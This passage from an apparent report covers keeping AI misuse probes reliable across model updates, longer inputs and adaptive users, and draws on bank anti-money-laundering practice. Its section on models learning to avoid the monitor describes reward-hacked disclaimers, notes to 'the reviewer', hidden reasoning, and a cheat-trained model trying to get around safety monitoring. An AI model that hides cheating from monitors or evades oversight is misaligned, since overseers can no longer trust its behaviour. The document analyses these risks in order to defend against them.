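The study covers two small models and linear probes that read only the last token of the prompt. Other researchers have found less damage. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) took probes that detect unsafe requests in four base models, which had only learned to predict text, and applied them to versions that the models' developers or DeepSeek had trained further. On the main test set, changes in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction that separated safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe can still work after such a rotation because it measures only movement along its own direction.

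The difference may come partly from which tokens the probes read. Tsatsos averaged the activations of the last eight tokens, while Duan used one. In twelve cells where Duan compared probes on the model's response with probes on the prompt, the response probes lost 0.08 AUROC and the prompt probes lost 0.03. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes that detect a text's authorship. They transferred well between the base and final versions of a model when they read the text itself, but less well when they read the position where the model forms its answer.

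### A frozen threshold can fail while AUROC holds steady

If an update raises every score by the same amount, more harmless items trigger an alert, but AUROC stays the same because it doesn't depend on the alert threshold.

Suppose that harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The false-positive rate at a threshold T is then:

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

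where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and T = 2.33, the rate is 1%. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the rate becomes 15%.

Shire and Kim (November 2026) set probes' thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probe or the threshold. When they moved a probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to the version trained to follow instructions, its false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUROC fell by less than 0.006.

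The rate can also fall. Between two releases of Mistral's instruction-following model, false positives dropped by about 95%, and the detection rate fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC again barely moved, from 0.978 to 0.973. This update would look like an improvement on a dashboard, because reviewers would see far fewer alerts and dismiss fewer of them.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests, which covered 16 updates, and fell by more than half in one. None of the 18 probes had a large drop by Duan's criteria. Most of the failures involved moving a probe from a base model to a chat model, which a lab with a product on the market would rarely do. The false-positive rate changed that much in only two of the eight updates between models that could already follow instructions.

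A lab can check for this without labelling anything new, as long as it has kept the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold. It runs them through the new model, calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and puts these into the formula to get the new false-positive rate. In Shire and Kim's tests at different layers, this check caught 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC caught 2%. The formula check wrongly flagged about 10% of the other cases. Counting how many stored prompts crossed the threshold worked about as well as the formula.

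The lab can repair this just as simply, by choosing a new threshold that 1% of the stored prompts exceed on the new model. In nine tests, this brought the false-positive rate back to within about 2% of its target. But a new threshold can't reverse a real loss in the probe's accuracy. In the Mistral test where false positives had risen to 15%, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the repair, compared with 40% before the update.

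Realignment doesn't remove the need for this step. The false-positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of Shire and Kim's tests with one common way of fitting the matrix, and in 13 with another. Duan reported that none of his probes needed recalibration, but he judged repairs by AUROC. Shifting or stretching all the scores doesn't change AUROC, so his test couldn't have detected a need for recalibration.

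### Relative representations

Realignment needs a new matrix after every update. An alternative is to train the probe on quantities that should change less from one model to the next. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each text by how close it is to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. Similarly, a ship's position can be given by its distances from several lighthouses, which stay the same even if the map's coordinates change.

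For each text, they join the activations from all of the model's layers into one long vector u. They do the same for each anchor, which gives a vector v, and calculate the angle between the two:

angle = arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|))

With 600 anchors, every text becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the size of the model. If a new model's representations are the same as the old model's but rotated, the angles don't change. To move a probe to a new model, the lab runs the 600 anchors through the new model once, with no labels or retraining needed.

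The researchers trained such probes on one model and used them on models from other developers, which is a harder test than an update to the same model. On average, the probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over random guessing. For unsafe responses to one set of prompts, AUROC was 0.95 for probes trained on the same model and 0.86 for probes trained on another. In a test modelled on Duan's, the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models after training the probes, and the angle-based probes also lost less accuracy than ordinary ones.

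Some transfers failed completely. A probe that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on that model reached 0.79, so the model's internals did contain the relevant information. Performance also fell more at a fixed false-positive rate than in AUROC, so a lab would still have to test the probe and its threshold on each new model.

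The method also takes more computation than a linear probe. On a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, comparing one token with 600 anchors takes about 79 million multiplications, while a linear probe takes 4,096. That is only about 1% of the work an 8-billion-parameter model does for each token, but the method loses much of the computational saving that made probes attractive.

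### When inputs get longer

Kramár and colleagues at Google encountered a different kind of drift, in which the model stayed the same but the traffic changed. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They made the long prompts by surrounding short requests with large amounts of code.

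| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention in ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

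Averaging scores across all the tokens in a long prompt hides a short harmful passage. An attention probe gives the harmful tokens more weight, but its weights must add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 50 harmful tokens gets 3,000 times as much weight as a harmless one. The harmful passage then has 99% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 13% in a prompt of a million, where the harmless tokens determine most of the score.

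The researchers' remedy, MultiMax, replaces the weighted average with a maximum. The probe has several "heads", each of which scores every token in its own way. It takes each head's highest score and adds these together:

score = max over tokens (head 1) + max over tokens (head 2) + …

Adding harmless text can't lower the maximum score, so a harmful passage counts as much in a million tokens as in a thousand. But the problem of repeated checks returns, because each added token is another chance of a false alarm. The MultiMax probe in the table flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and two other versions flagged 44% and 82%.

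Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design for further tests. It takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then the maximum over all the windows, so one odd token has less influence and a harmful passage still stands out. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

They also combined the probe with a language model in a cascade that has two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. Only prompts between the two go to the language model. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the probe never blocks anything without a second check. With Gemini 2.5 Flash deciding 8% of the cases, their cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

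A language model handles unfamiliar traffic better than a probe does, so the cascade should lose less accuracy to drift than a probe alone. This only helps if the probe gives unfamiliar prompts uncertain scores, so that they are passed to the language model. The linear probe that missed 99% of long attacks gave them low scores, and a cascade built on it could have dismissed many of them without running the language model.

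The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, and 42% of those that another AI system had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21% of the same attacks, so the problem isn't limited to probes. The best methods had overall error rates of only 2 to 3%, partly because the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They tested only monitors that read the user's input, and the main study covered only cyber misuse.

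### How a monitor inherits its own blind spots

The obvious response to drift is to retrain the monitor on recent traffic, which someone must first label. In card fraud, investigators quickly label the few alerts they check, but labels for all other payments come later, from cardholders' complaints.

Fraud labels can take days to arrive. In the system studied in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the bank had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to ten days. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their statements, so some labels are wrong even after that wait.

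Dal Pozzolo found that it works best to train one model on investigators' decisions and another on the delayed labels, and combine their scores. The investigators' decisions are recent but cover only payments that already looked suspicious, while the delayed labels cover all kinds of payment but describe last week's fraud. If the bank trained a single model on both, the many old labels would outweigh the few recent ones.

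A lab that looks for dangerous requests gets hardly any delayed labels. Suppose its traffic contains 100 requests for phishing kits and 100 requests for malware disguised as homework. The monitor flags 90 of the first kind and 10 of the second, and reviewers confirm all 100 alerts. If the lab then retrains the monitor and labels every unflagged request harmless, the training data will contain 90 disguised requests labelled harmless and only 10 labelled harmful. The new monitor will learn that such requests are usually harmless and may catch even fewer of them. The lab's records will also show no misses, because the lab knows only about the harmful requests that the monitor caught.

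The remedy is to label some traffic that raised no alert, chosen at random. If reviewers read a share r of that traffic, each harmful item they find stands for 1/r items:

estimated number missed = harmful items found / r

Suppose a monitor caught 700 harmful exchanges in a month, and a million other exchanges raised no alert. Reviewers check a random 1% of that million, or 10,000, and find three that are harmful. This suggests the monitor missed about 300 in total, for a detection rate of 70%. Because the estimate rests on only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 92%. A language model can do the first reading to reduce the cost, but then the estimate leaves out any harmful exchanges that the language model also misses.

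The lab can improve the estimate by reading more exchanges with middling scores, where misses are more likely, and fewer with low scores. It has to record each exchange's chance of being picked, so that a miss found in a group sampled at 10% counts as ten and one found in a group sampled at 0.1% counts as a thousand. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) examines ways to choose extra card payments for investigators to check. Checking these payments can help a model learn faster, but investigators can use them to estimate how much it misses only if every payment has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

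Random checks also go out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that a firm can't establish the current risk of its automated decisions from scores and old labels alone. Until new labels arrive, everything the firm has observed is consistent with all of the latest decisions being right and with all of them being wrong. The firm has to assume some limit on how quickly things can get worse, and Deng builds that assumption into the rule for when a system may act by itself:

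highest plausible error rate in past checks + assumed worsening per month × average age of the checks ≤ limit

Suppose the limit on the error rate is 1%, the checks suggest a rate of at most 0.6%, and the firm assumes that this could rise by 0.1 percentage points a month. The firm can then rely on the checks until their average age is four months. After that, people have to take over the decisions until new checks come in.

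In simulations on three public datasets, this rule let the system decide 67 to 84% of cases automatically, while people reviewed 24 to 46%. These shares add up to more than 100% because people also checked some of the automated decisions. Too few checks meant the system had to wait longer before it could act alone, while too many used up the time that automation was meant to save.

### A maintenance routine for probes

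The banks in the HKMA review examined their monitoring systems every 12 to 24 months. Some also did so after particular events, such as a surge in alerts, a new product or a newly discovered type of crime. A lab should rely mainly on events:

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| Quantization | False-positive and detection rates on stored prompts |
| Fine-tuning or a new model version | The same, at every layer in use, plus a newly trained probe for comparison |
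| A new product, or longer inputs | A new test set made from that kind of traffic |
| A change in the rules | Stored examples, relabelled under the new rules |
| An unexplained rise or fall in alerts | A random sample from both sides of the threshold |

The lab therefore needs to keep two sets of prompts, one harmless and one harmful, that it never uses for training. It should keep adding to the harmful set because attacks change.

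Before switching to a new model, the lab can run the old and new systems side by side on a sample of live traffic, without letting the new one block anything. The two monitors can flag similar numbers of exchanges but not the same ones. For example, the old monitor might flag 500 and the new one 520, with only 430 on both lists. Reviewers then need to read the 70 that only the old monitor flagged and the 90 that only the new one flagged, rather than all 590. They will learn what the lab would lose and gain by switching, but not what both monitors miss.

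After the switch, the lab should track the monitor's scores on both stored prompts and live traffic. Scores on stored prompts can change only if the model or the monitor changes, while scores on live traffic also change when users' requests change. So if live scores move and stored ones don't, the traffic has changed. If neither moves but random checks find more misses, harmful requests may have taken a form the probe can't distinguish from harmless ones, or reviewers may be applying a new definition of harm.

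The most useful number to track is the share of scores above the threshold. General-purpose statistical tests for any change in the scores are too sensitive. One test that Shire and Kim tried caught 97% of the harmful shifts but also raised an alarm for 46% of the updates that did no serious damage.

The lab should decide in advance when a probe must stop blocking users by itself. It might set the limits at twice the intended false-positive rate, a detection rate ten percentage points below the one at launch, or more than four months since the last random checks. A probe that breaches any limit should immediately stop blocking users by itself, but its alerts should continue to go to a second monitor. Staff can then reset the threshold, which takes minutes, and realign or retrain the probe if that isn't enough.

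If a retrained probe still fails on the stored prompts, the lab should withdraw it. The new model may no longer represent the property in a way that a simple probe can read. A text monitor has to take over all the traffic before the lab switches the probe off, to avoid the kind of gap that TD Bank left when it paused its scenarios. If the text monitor would cost too much, the lab can keep serving the old model, on which the probe still works, until it has a monitor for the new one.

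## People and models that adapt to the monitor

Evasion is a change in behaviour that the monitor causes, as when someone deposits $9,000 because the bank must report anything above $10,000. Ordinary drift would happen even without a monitor, as when a café's customers start paying by phone. Retraining can catch up with ordinary drift, but each correction to an evaded monitor may provoke another change.

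Evasion can be visible in the totals. In an invented example, a bank receives 1,000 cash deposits of $8,000 to $9,000 in a month and 800 of $10,000 to $11,000. It would expect about 900 between $9,000 and $10,000. If it receives 1,400, the $10,000 reporting limit probably explains roughly 500 of them, but the bank can't tell which 500, or whether those customers had anything to hide.

### How a public limit led to a new crime

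The US threshold for reporting cash was easy to avoid because it was public, fixed, and the same for everyone. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reports that lawmakers wanted to raise the $10,000 threshold, which dates from 1970. A higher threshold would mean fewer reports, but people could still avoid it by splitting their cash into smaller amounts.

The Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994) shows how naturally people respond to such a limit. In 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Reno casino where he owed $160,000. The government never claimed the cash came from crime. An official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. A casino employee then took him to nearby banks. When he learned that banks had to report too, he bought checks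 for less than $10,000 each from different banks.

A few years earlier, Ratzlaf might have broken no law. The bank, not the customer, had to file the report, and the Department of Justice's *Structuring* explains that several appeals courts did not consider splitting cash a crime. This made drug launderers harder to prosecute, so in 1986 Congress outlawed splitting transactions to evade the report. Prosecutors could then convict someone for the evasion without proving where the money came from.

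The Supreme Court voted five to four to overturn Ratzlaf's conviction, because the government hadn't proved he knew that splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the person meant to evade the report. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

The court had warned that splitting cash is "not inevitably nefarious". It gave the example of a business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she thinks reports make a tax audit more likely. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's tax inspectorate (TIGTA), supported the warning. It found that IRS investigators had used the law mainly against people whose income was legal. According to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing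 anti-structuring cases*, the money was legal in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations in which auditors could determine its source.

Regulators now ask banks not to treat deposits just under $10,000 as conclusive evidence of structuring. The FFIEC's *Appendix G* says that if a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday, the bank should look into the account but shouldn't assume structuring. Guidance from October 2025, described in Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025), adds that an amount near $10,000 isn't enough by itself to require a suspicious activity report.

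AI labs should be careful for the same reason. A biologist whose harmless question triggers a block will reword it, and so will someone seeking a weapon. A run of reworded requests justifies a closer look at the account, but it is weak evidence for a ban.

### Adding up activity over time and across accounts

Banks also counter structuring by adding transactions together. Under eCFR's *Aggregation* rule, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they were made by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. The rule covers all of a bank's domestic branches and all the accounts involved. FinCEN counts information in a bank's computer systems as the bank's knowledge, even if no employee noticed it.

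A daily total would still miss the café owner, who made her four deposits on different days. Scenarios therefore add up deposits over longer periods, such as 14 days, in which hers come to about $36,000. A longer period slows evasion but doesn't prevent it. If a bank investigates anyone who deposits more than $20,000 in cash in a fortnight, a launderer with $1 million needs almost two years to deposit it unnoticed through one account. The bank also has to link accounts that share an owner, address or phone number, because otherwise the launderer can save time by opening more accounts. Some links will be wrong, such as those between students who share a house.

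The government can lower the reporting limit in areas where it expects trouble. Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026) describes an order that, until March 2027, requires certain businesses in parts of eight counties to report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000. The lower limit leaves less room for evasion, but it is also public, so the incentive to evade it remains.

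Adding up weak evidence can be just as useful to a lab. Suppose that one account in a million is running a cyberattack, and that an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to send each of the requests a particular account makes. Any one of these requests alone raises the chance that the account belongs to an attacker to only about one in 500,000, which would not justify an alert. After 20 independent requests, the odds have doubled 20 times, and the chance is about 51%.

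Real requests are rarely independent. A hired security tester might send 20 suspicious requests for one innocent reason, so the true chance would be lower than 51%. A monitor that scores whole accounts needs its own threshold, set using the accounts of honest customers, including testers.

### Should a lab keep every prompt for a month?

A lab can examine requests together only if it keeps some record of them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The company explains that some attacks "only become visible across multiple requests", and that larger operations, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, surface only when its classifiers can examine many requests together. Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations, so the change affected business customers whose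 agreements said it would store nothing.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who stole an organisation's access key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A 30-day record would have covered that whole period, but the case doesn't show that keeping one would have stopped the attacker sooner. Nearly all the misuse Anthropic describes there involved less capable models, which the new rule doesn't cover.

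The privacy objection is that Anthropic stores everyone's prompts to find a few offenders. Prompts can contain legal advice, medical records or plans for a new product, and thieves can steal stored data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* objects that the rule overrides agreements customers had negotiated, and that Anthropic decides which risks are acceptable without real public governance.

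By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them only in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag. A log they can't alter records every access. These limits protect customers from curious employees, but they don't help a law firm whose rules don't allow outsiders to hold privileged documents.

After such complaints, Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer stores the records in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated monitors search a rolling window of traffic for signs of misuse and send alerts to the customer's staff. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called this a reversal, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists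 30 days of data retention as the default for models released in November 2026. Eligible businesses can use Fable models without retention until the new system is ready.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, which also checks related interactions together. OpenAI's staff would see an alert's category and severity, but would see the content only if the customer chose to share it, for example in an appeal.

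Letting customers review their own alerts works well when someone has stolen a customer's key, because the customer wants to catch the thief, but it works badly if the customer is the offender. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check such a customer's traffic, but they can miss a campaign whose individual requests look harmless. Offenders who spread a campaign over several companies' accounts would also be harder to find if each company held its own records.

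A lab could instead keep only the scores. A probe reduces an exchange to one number, so a month of scores for each account would reveal far less than a month of prompts. But reviewers couldn't read the exchange that caused a high score, and the lab couldn't search old traffic with a better monitor the way Anthropic did after its eleven-month gap.

### Dissimilar monitors, insiders and rival labs

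Adaptive attackers can still defeat probes, as Kramár and colleagues acknowledge in their study of Gemini. A lab therefore needs other monitors that fail in different ways. If two monitors each catch 90% of harmful exchanges, and both read everything and can raise an alert on their own, together they catch 99% if their misses are independent but only 90% if they miss the same exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe agreed less with a text monitor than two text monitors did with each other, which is a reason to combine probes with text monitors.

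How the monitors are arranged matters as much as which ones are chosen. In a cascade, the same pair would catch only 81%, because the second monitor would check only what the first had flagged. Running both monitors on everything costs more and raises more false alarms. A compromise is to keep the cascade and also send the second monitor all the traffic from accounts with a suspicious history.

An employee who can see a monitor's threshold can help others evade it by passing it on, and one who can change the settings can create an exemption. rud.is reports that there are simple ways to disable Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, and that its protections for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, aren't meant to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to those weights. A lab could apply the same rule to changing a threshold or exempting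 an account, and let someone outside the monitoring team read the log of changes.

Offenders can also go to a competitor. Suppose one lab catches 90 of every 100 offenders and another catches 30. If 100 offenders move from the first lab to the second, the number who succeed rises from 10 to 70. The first lab sees its alerts fall and may think it has deterred them. Labs can reduce this problem by warning each other. Anthropic says it shares what it learns about malicious users with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Offenders who stay with one lab can similarly move to the product or type of account with the weakest monitoring.

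### What should a lab reveal about its rules?

In banking, the cash limit is public law and regulators publish typical signs of laundering, but card companies keep their blocking rules confidential, and banks can't tell customers about suspicious activity reports.

Anthropic has similarly published its four categories of cybersecurity requests for Claude Fable 5, with dozens of examples, but not the scores at which its classifiers block them. Security testers can learn from the categories that the model will refuse to write exploits and that they need another tool. The categories are of little use to criminals, who already knew that ransomware was forbidden, but publishing the exact scores would help criminals more than testers.

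Users can learn about even a secret threshold, because each block shows which side of it a request fell on. A lab should therefore estimate how much less its monitor would catch if the threshold became public. If the monitor would miss most of what it now catches, improving it matters more than hiding the threshold better.

Secrecy makes decisions harder to contest. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans, or 3%. That figure doesn't separate appeals that failed because the user had broken the rules from those that failed because the user couldn't tell what to disprove.

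Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a lab's claims. Anthropic told Congress that its normal safeguards would have prevented three incidents in which its models broke into real systems. The Office of Rep. Casar replied that "no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" that claim while the company withholds the logs.

An organisation can test a secret rule by inviting people to break it. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether it pays for them. By contrast, an outsider who tested a bank's cash controls by splitting deposits could be prosecuted.

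Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks takes secrecy into account. It adds up scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. A public jailbreak gets the top score for ease of finding, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can get zero. The zero is reasonable if nobody else has found the jailbreak, but the lab can't know that.

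Paying people to report flaws doesn't guarantee that they act in good faith either. According to Anthropic's September threat report, one extortionist claimed to have collected legitimate payments of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies he was extorting. Companies that pay for reports still have to monitor the accounts of the people who send them.

### When a model learns to avoid the monitor

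Anthropic has another reason for secrecy that banks don't share. According to rud.is, the company left specific weaknesses of its internal monitoring out of its public risk report partly so that a future model couldn't learn them from its training data.

A more direct problem arises if a lab uses a monitor's alerts to train the model being monitored. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it the most reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lab subtracts 10 points whenever a monitor detects cheating:

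| What the model does | Reward for the task | Chance of an alert | Average reward after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 6 | 0% | 6 |
| Cheats openly | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Cheats in a way the monitor rarely detects | 10 | 10% | 9 |

The penalty makes open cheating less rewarding than honesty, as the lab intended. But hidden cheating gets the highest reward, so training will reinforce it if the model ever tries it. Alerts will then become rare, just as they would if the model had stopped cheating.

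The penalty would work if the monitor caught more than 40% of even the best-hidden cheating, because cheating would then earn less than 6 points on average. With a penalty of 100 points, catching just over 4% would be enough, but a monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of honest solutions would reduce their average reward from 6 to 1. The lab would also struggle to check whether its monitor had reached either detection rate, because it would have to measure the cheating that the monitor misses.

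A model trained against a text monitor may learn to write something different. If the monitor is a probe, training can change the activations so that the model still cheats but the probe no longer detects it. Launderers adapt too, but a bank doesn't train them against its own alerts.

Anthropic has seen a model learn to produce the rewarded signal instead of the intended behaviour. In February 2026, while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, a reward meant to encourage honesty led the model to add excessive disclaimers. The model also began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training tasks.

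Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. It tries hard to avoid this because the model might learn to hide its real reasoning, which would make monitors that read the written reasoning less useful. The company presents this as a concern and doesn't report how often it happens.

Anthropic built a classifier for its cybersecurity tests after its models attacked real systems in the summer of 2026. If a model tries to break out of the test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic then built a similar classifier for training, "modified to avoid incentivizing the model to evade" it. Anthropic doesn't say what it modified or whether the classifier reads activations. The original design could have created such an incentive even without an explicit penalty, because a model may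 lose its reward when its task ends early. Discarding the flagged attempts would create a weaker incentive, but the model would still learn from any cheating that the classifier missed.

The safest course is to keep some monitors out of training altogether. If alerts from a monitor used in training fall from 5% of tasks to 0.5%, but alerts from one kept out of training fall only from 5% to 3%, the lab has reason to suspect that the model has learned to hide much of its cheating. If both fall to 0.5%, the improvement is more likely to be real, provided the two monitors are different enough that a model wouldn't learn to avoid both at once.

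The drawback is that the lab can't use its best evidence of misbehaviour to train the misbehaviour away. It also has to build and maintain an extra monitor, using labelled examples that might have improved the first. When the reserved monitor finds cheating, the lab can still fix the tasks that reward it, as Anthropic did in February, but this takes more work than adding a penalty.

A model may try to evade a monitor even if the monitor was kept out of its training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. The company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations it ran for comparison.

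A reserved monitor can also lose its independence gradually. If a lab trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alerts, it may pick the version that hides its cheating best. This risk is small if the lab uses the monitor only once, to veto a release, and much larger if developers consult it every week to decide what to change. A lab that wants a reliable final check should limit how often developers see the monitor's results and keep at least one monitor that they don't consult until the model is finished.

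## Records, testing and outside checks

A monitor is auditable if someone who did not run it can find out what data it received, what it did and why. That person might be a regulator, an outside auditor or a new employee investigating a two-year-old incident. None of them can rely on other people's memories, so the lab has to keep records showing whether a probe was running on a given day, which threshold it used and who closed its alerts.

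Auditing a monitor is different from explaining one of its scores. If a prompt scored 0.95, an engineer may be able to show which tokens raised the score, but that wouldn't reveal that somebody had exempted half the accounts or that an analyst had dismissed the alert without reading it. HSBC used plain rules that anyone could read, and its monitoring still failed for eight years. An auditor can check even a probe that nobody fully understands if the lab has kept good records and lets the auditor test it.

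### What US banks have to document and test

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on model risk, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The agencies asked banks to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works and where it fails. They also asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who have no stake in the model and enough authority to get it changed. These critics were to examine the model's design, monitor its performance in use and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. That comparison is hard for AML models because banks rarely learn the outcomes.

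On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7, along with a 2021 statement on how to apply it to AML systems. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new version, described in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), still covers testing, validation and governance but sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

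The new guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, which include many AML scenarios. It excludes generative AI because the technology is changing so quickly. A linear probe is an ordinary statistical classifier, so the guidance would arguably cover a bank's probe but not the language model whose activations it reads, or a second language model that reviews the probe's alerts. American Banker reports that bankers will have to resolve many questions about AI themselves. The agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

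Since 2017, Part 504 of New York's banking regulations has required banks supervised by NYDFS to document their scenarios, assumptions and thresholds, and to test their monitoring end to end before and after putting it into use. The tests must follow the data from the source systems through the transaction codes and scenario logic to the alerts. Such tests check for missing transaction codes, the fault that left most of TD Bank's payments unmonitored.

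Every April the bank's board or a senior officer must also certify that the system complies, and the bank must keep the supporting records for five years. Signing gives a named person a strong reason to ask whether the monitor works, though it doesn't ensure that it does. That reason is stronger because regulators have fined an individual officer over U.S. Bank's failures.

In 1992 Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for AML programmes, including an independent audit, and in 2001 it required programmes that meet such standards. FinCEN (2026) notes that either a bank's own staff or an outside party may do the independent testing.

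### Look-back reviews and imposed monitors

When testing uncovers a fault, a regulator can order a look-back review. The bank runs a corrected monitor over its stored records, investigates the new alerts and files the reports it should have filed at the time. HSBC filed 1,780 late reports after finding its faulty suppression rule, and U.S. Bank filed 1,528 after it removed its caps.

The designer of a look-back chooses which period, customers and corrected rules it covers, and each choice can leave something out. A bank designing its own look-back could use these choices to make its past look better than it was, so regulators often insist on an outside consultant.

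In the worst cases, the authorities install a monitor, here meaning a person or firm that watches the bank for several years and reports on its progress. Prosecutors or regulators usually impose these monitors through a settlement, at the bank's expense, though people often call them court-appointed. TD Bank's 2024 settlements imposed a three-year monitorship under its plea agreement and a four-year monitorship under FinCEN's order.

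A monitor imposed on a bank can see far more than the public learns. HSBC accepted one in December 2012 under a five-year agreement with US prosecutors over earlier money-laundering failures. A customer asked to read one of the monitor's reports, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that it could stay secret. The FCA later found HSBC's British monitoring deficient over an eight-year period that covered almost all of the agreement. Outsiders can't tell whether the monitor missed those problems or reported them privately.

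Outside checks also depend on honest answers. Morrison Foerster reports that Swedbank agreed in July 2026 to pay NYDFS $50 million for withholding information from an investigation that began with the Panama Papers. The penalty was not for how the bank handled money laundering.

### Did paperwork displace detection?

Banks have long complained that these demands make them better at documenting their monitoring than at catching criminals. The Wolfsberg Group says banks keep adding scenarios to show they cover every published warning sign, even when, according to their own data, a scenario almost never finds anything. It also lists model-risk management among the burdens that slow the adoption of better methods.

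For example, in October 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. FinCEN (2025) explains that people gradually came to treat this suggestion as a duty to re-examine every customer after a report. In October 2025 FinCEN and four other agencies said that no such duty exists. They also confirmed that a bank need not document a decision not to report, and that a short statement is usually enough if it chooses to do so. John Hurley, a Treasury under secretary, had earlier acknowledged complaints about the "increasingly onerous" documentation that examiners expected, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Another commentary on Mondaq still calls it prudent to record decisions not to report.

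In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader change, quoting the Treasury secretary's criticism of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". Banks could move resources from low-risk to high-risk customers, and once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators would act mainly on significant or systemic failures. Banking regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking certain actions (FinCEN, 2026). Independent testing would remain compulsory. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July, and Morrison Foerster still described both as proposals in late October. In November FinCEN published another proposal, on how banks check their customers, which the FDIC (2026) welcomed as giving banks more flexibility.

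The argument that banks would catch more crime if they wrote less down is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is true, and the banks making it would save money. Records also supplied much of the evidence against the worst offenders. FinCEN could show that TD's managers knew about the gap because there were records of a rejected proposal from 2012 and an assessment from 2017.

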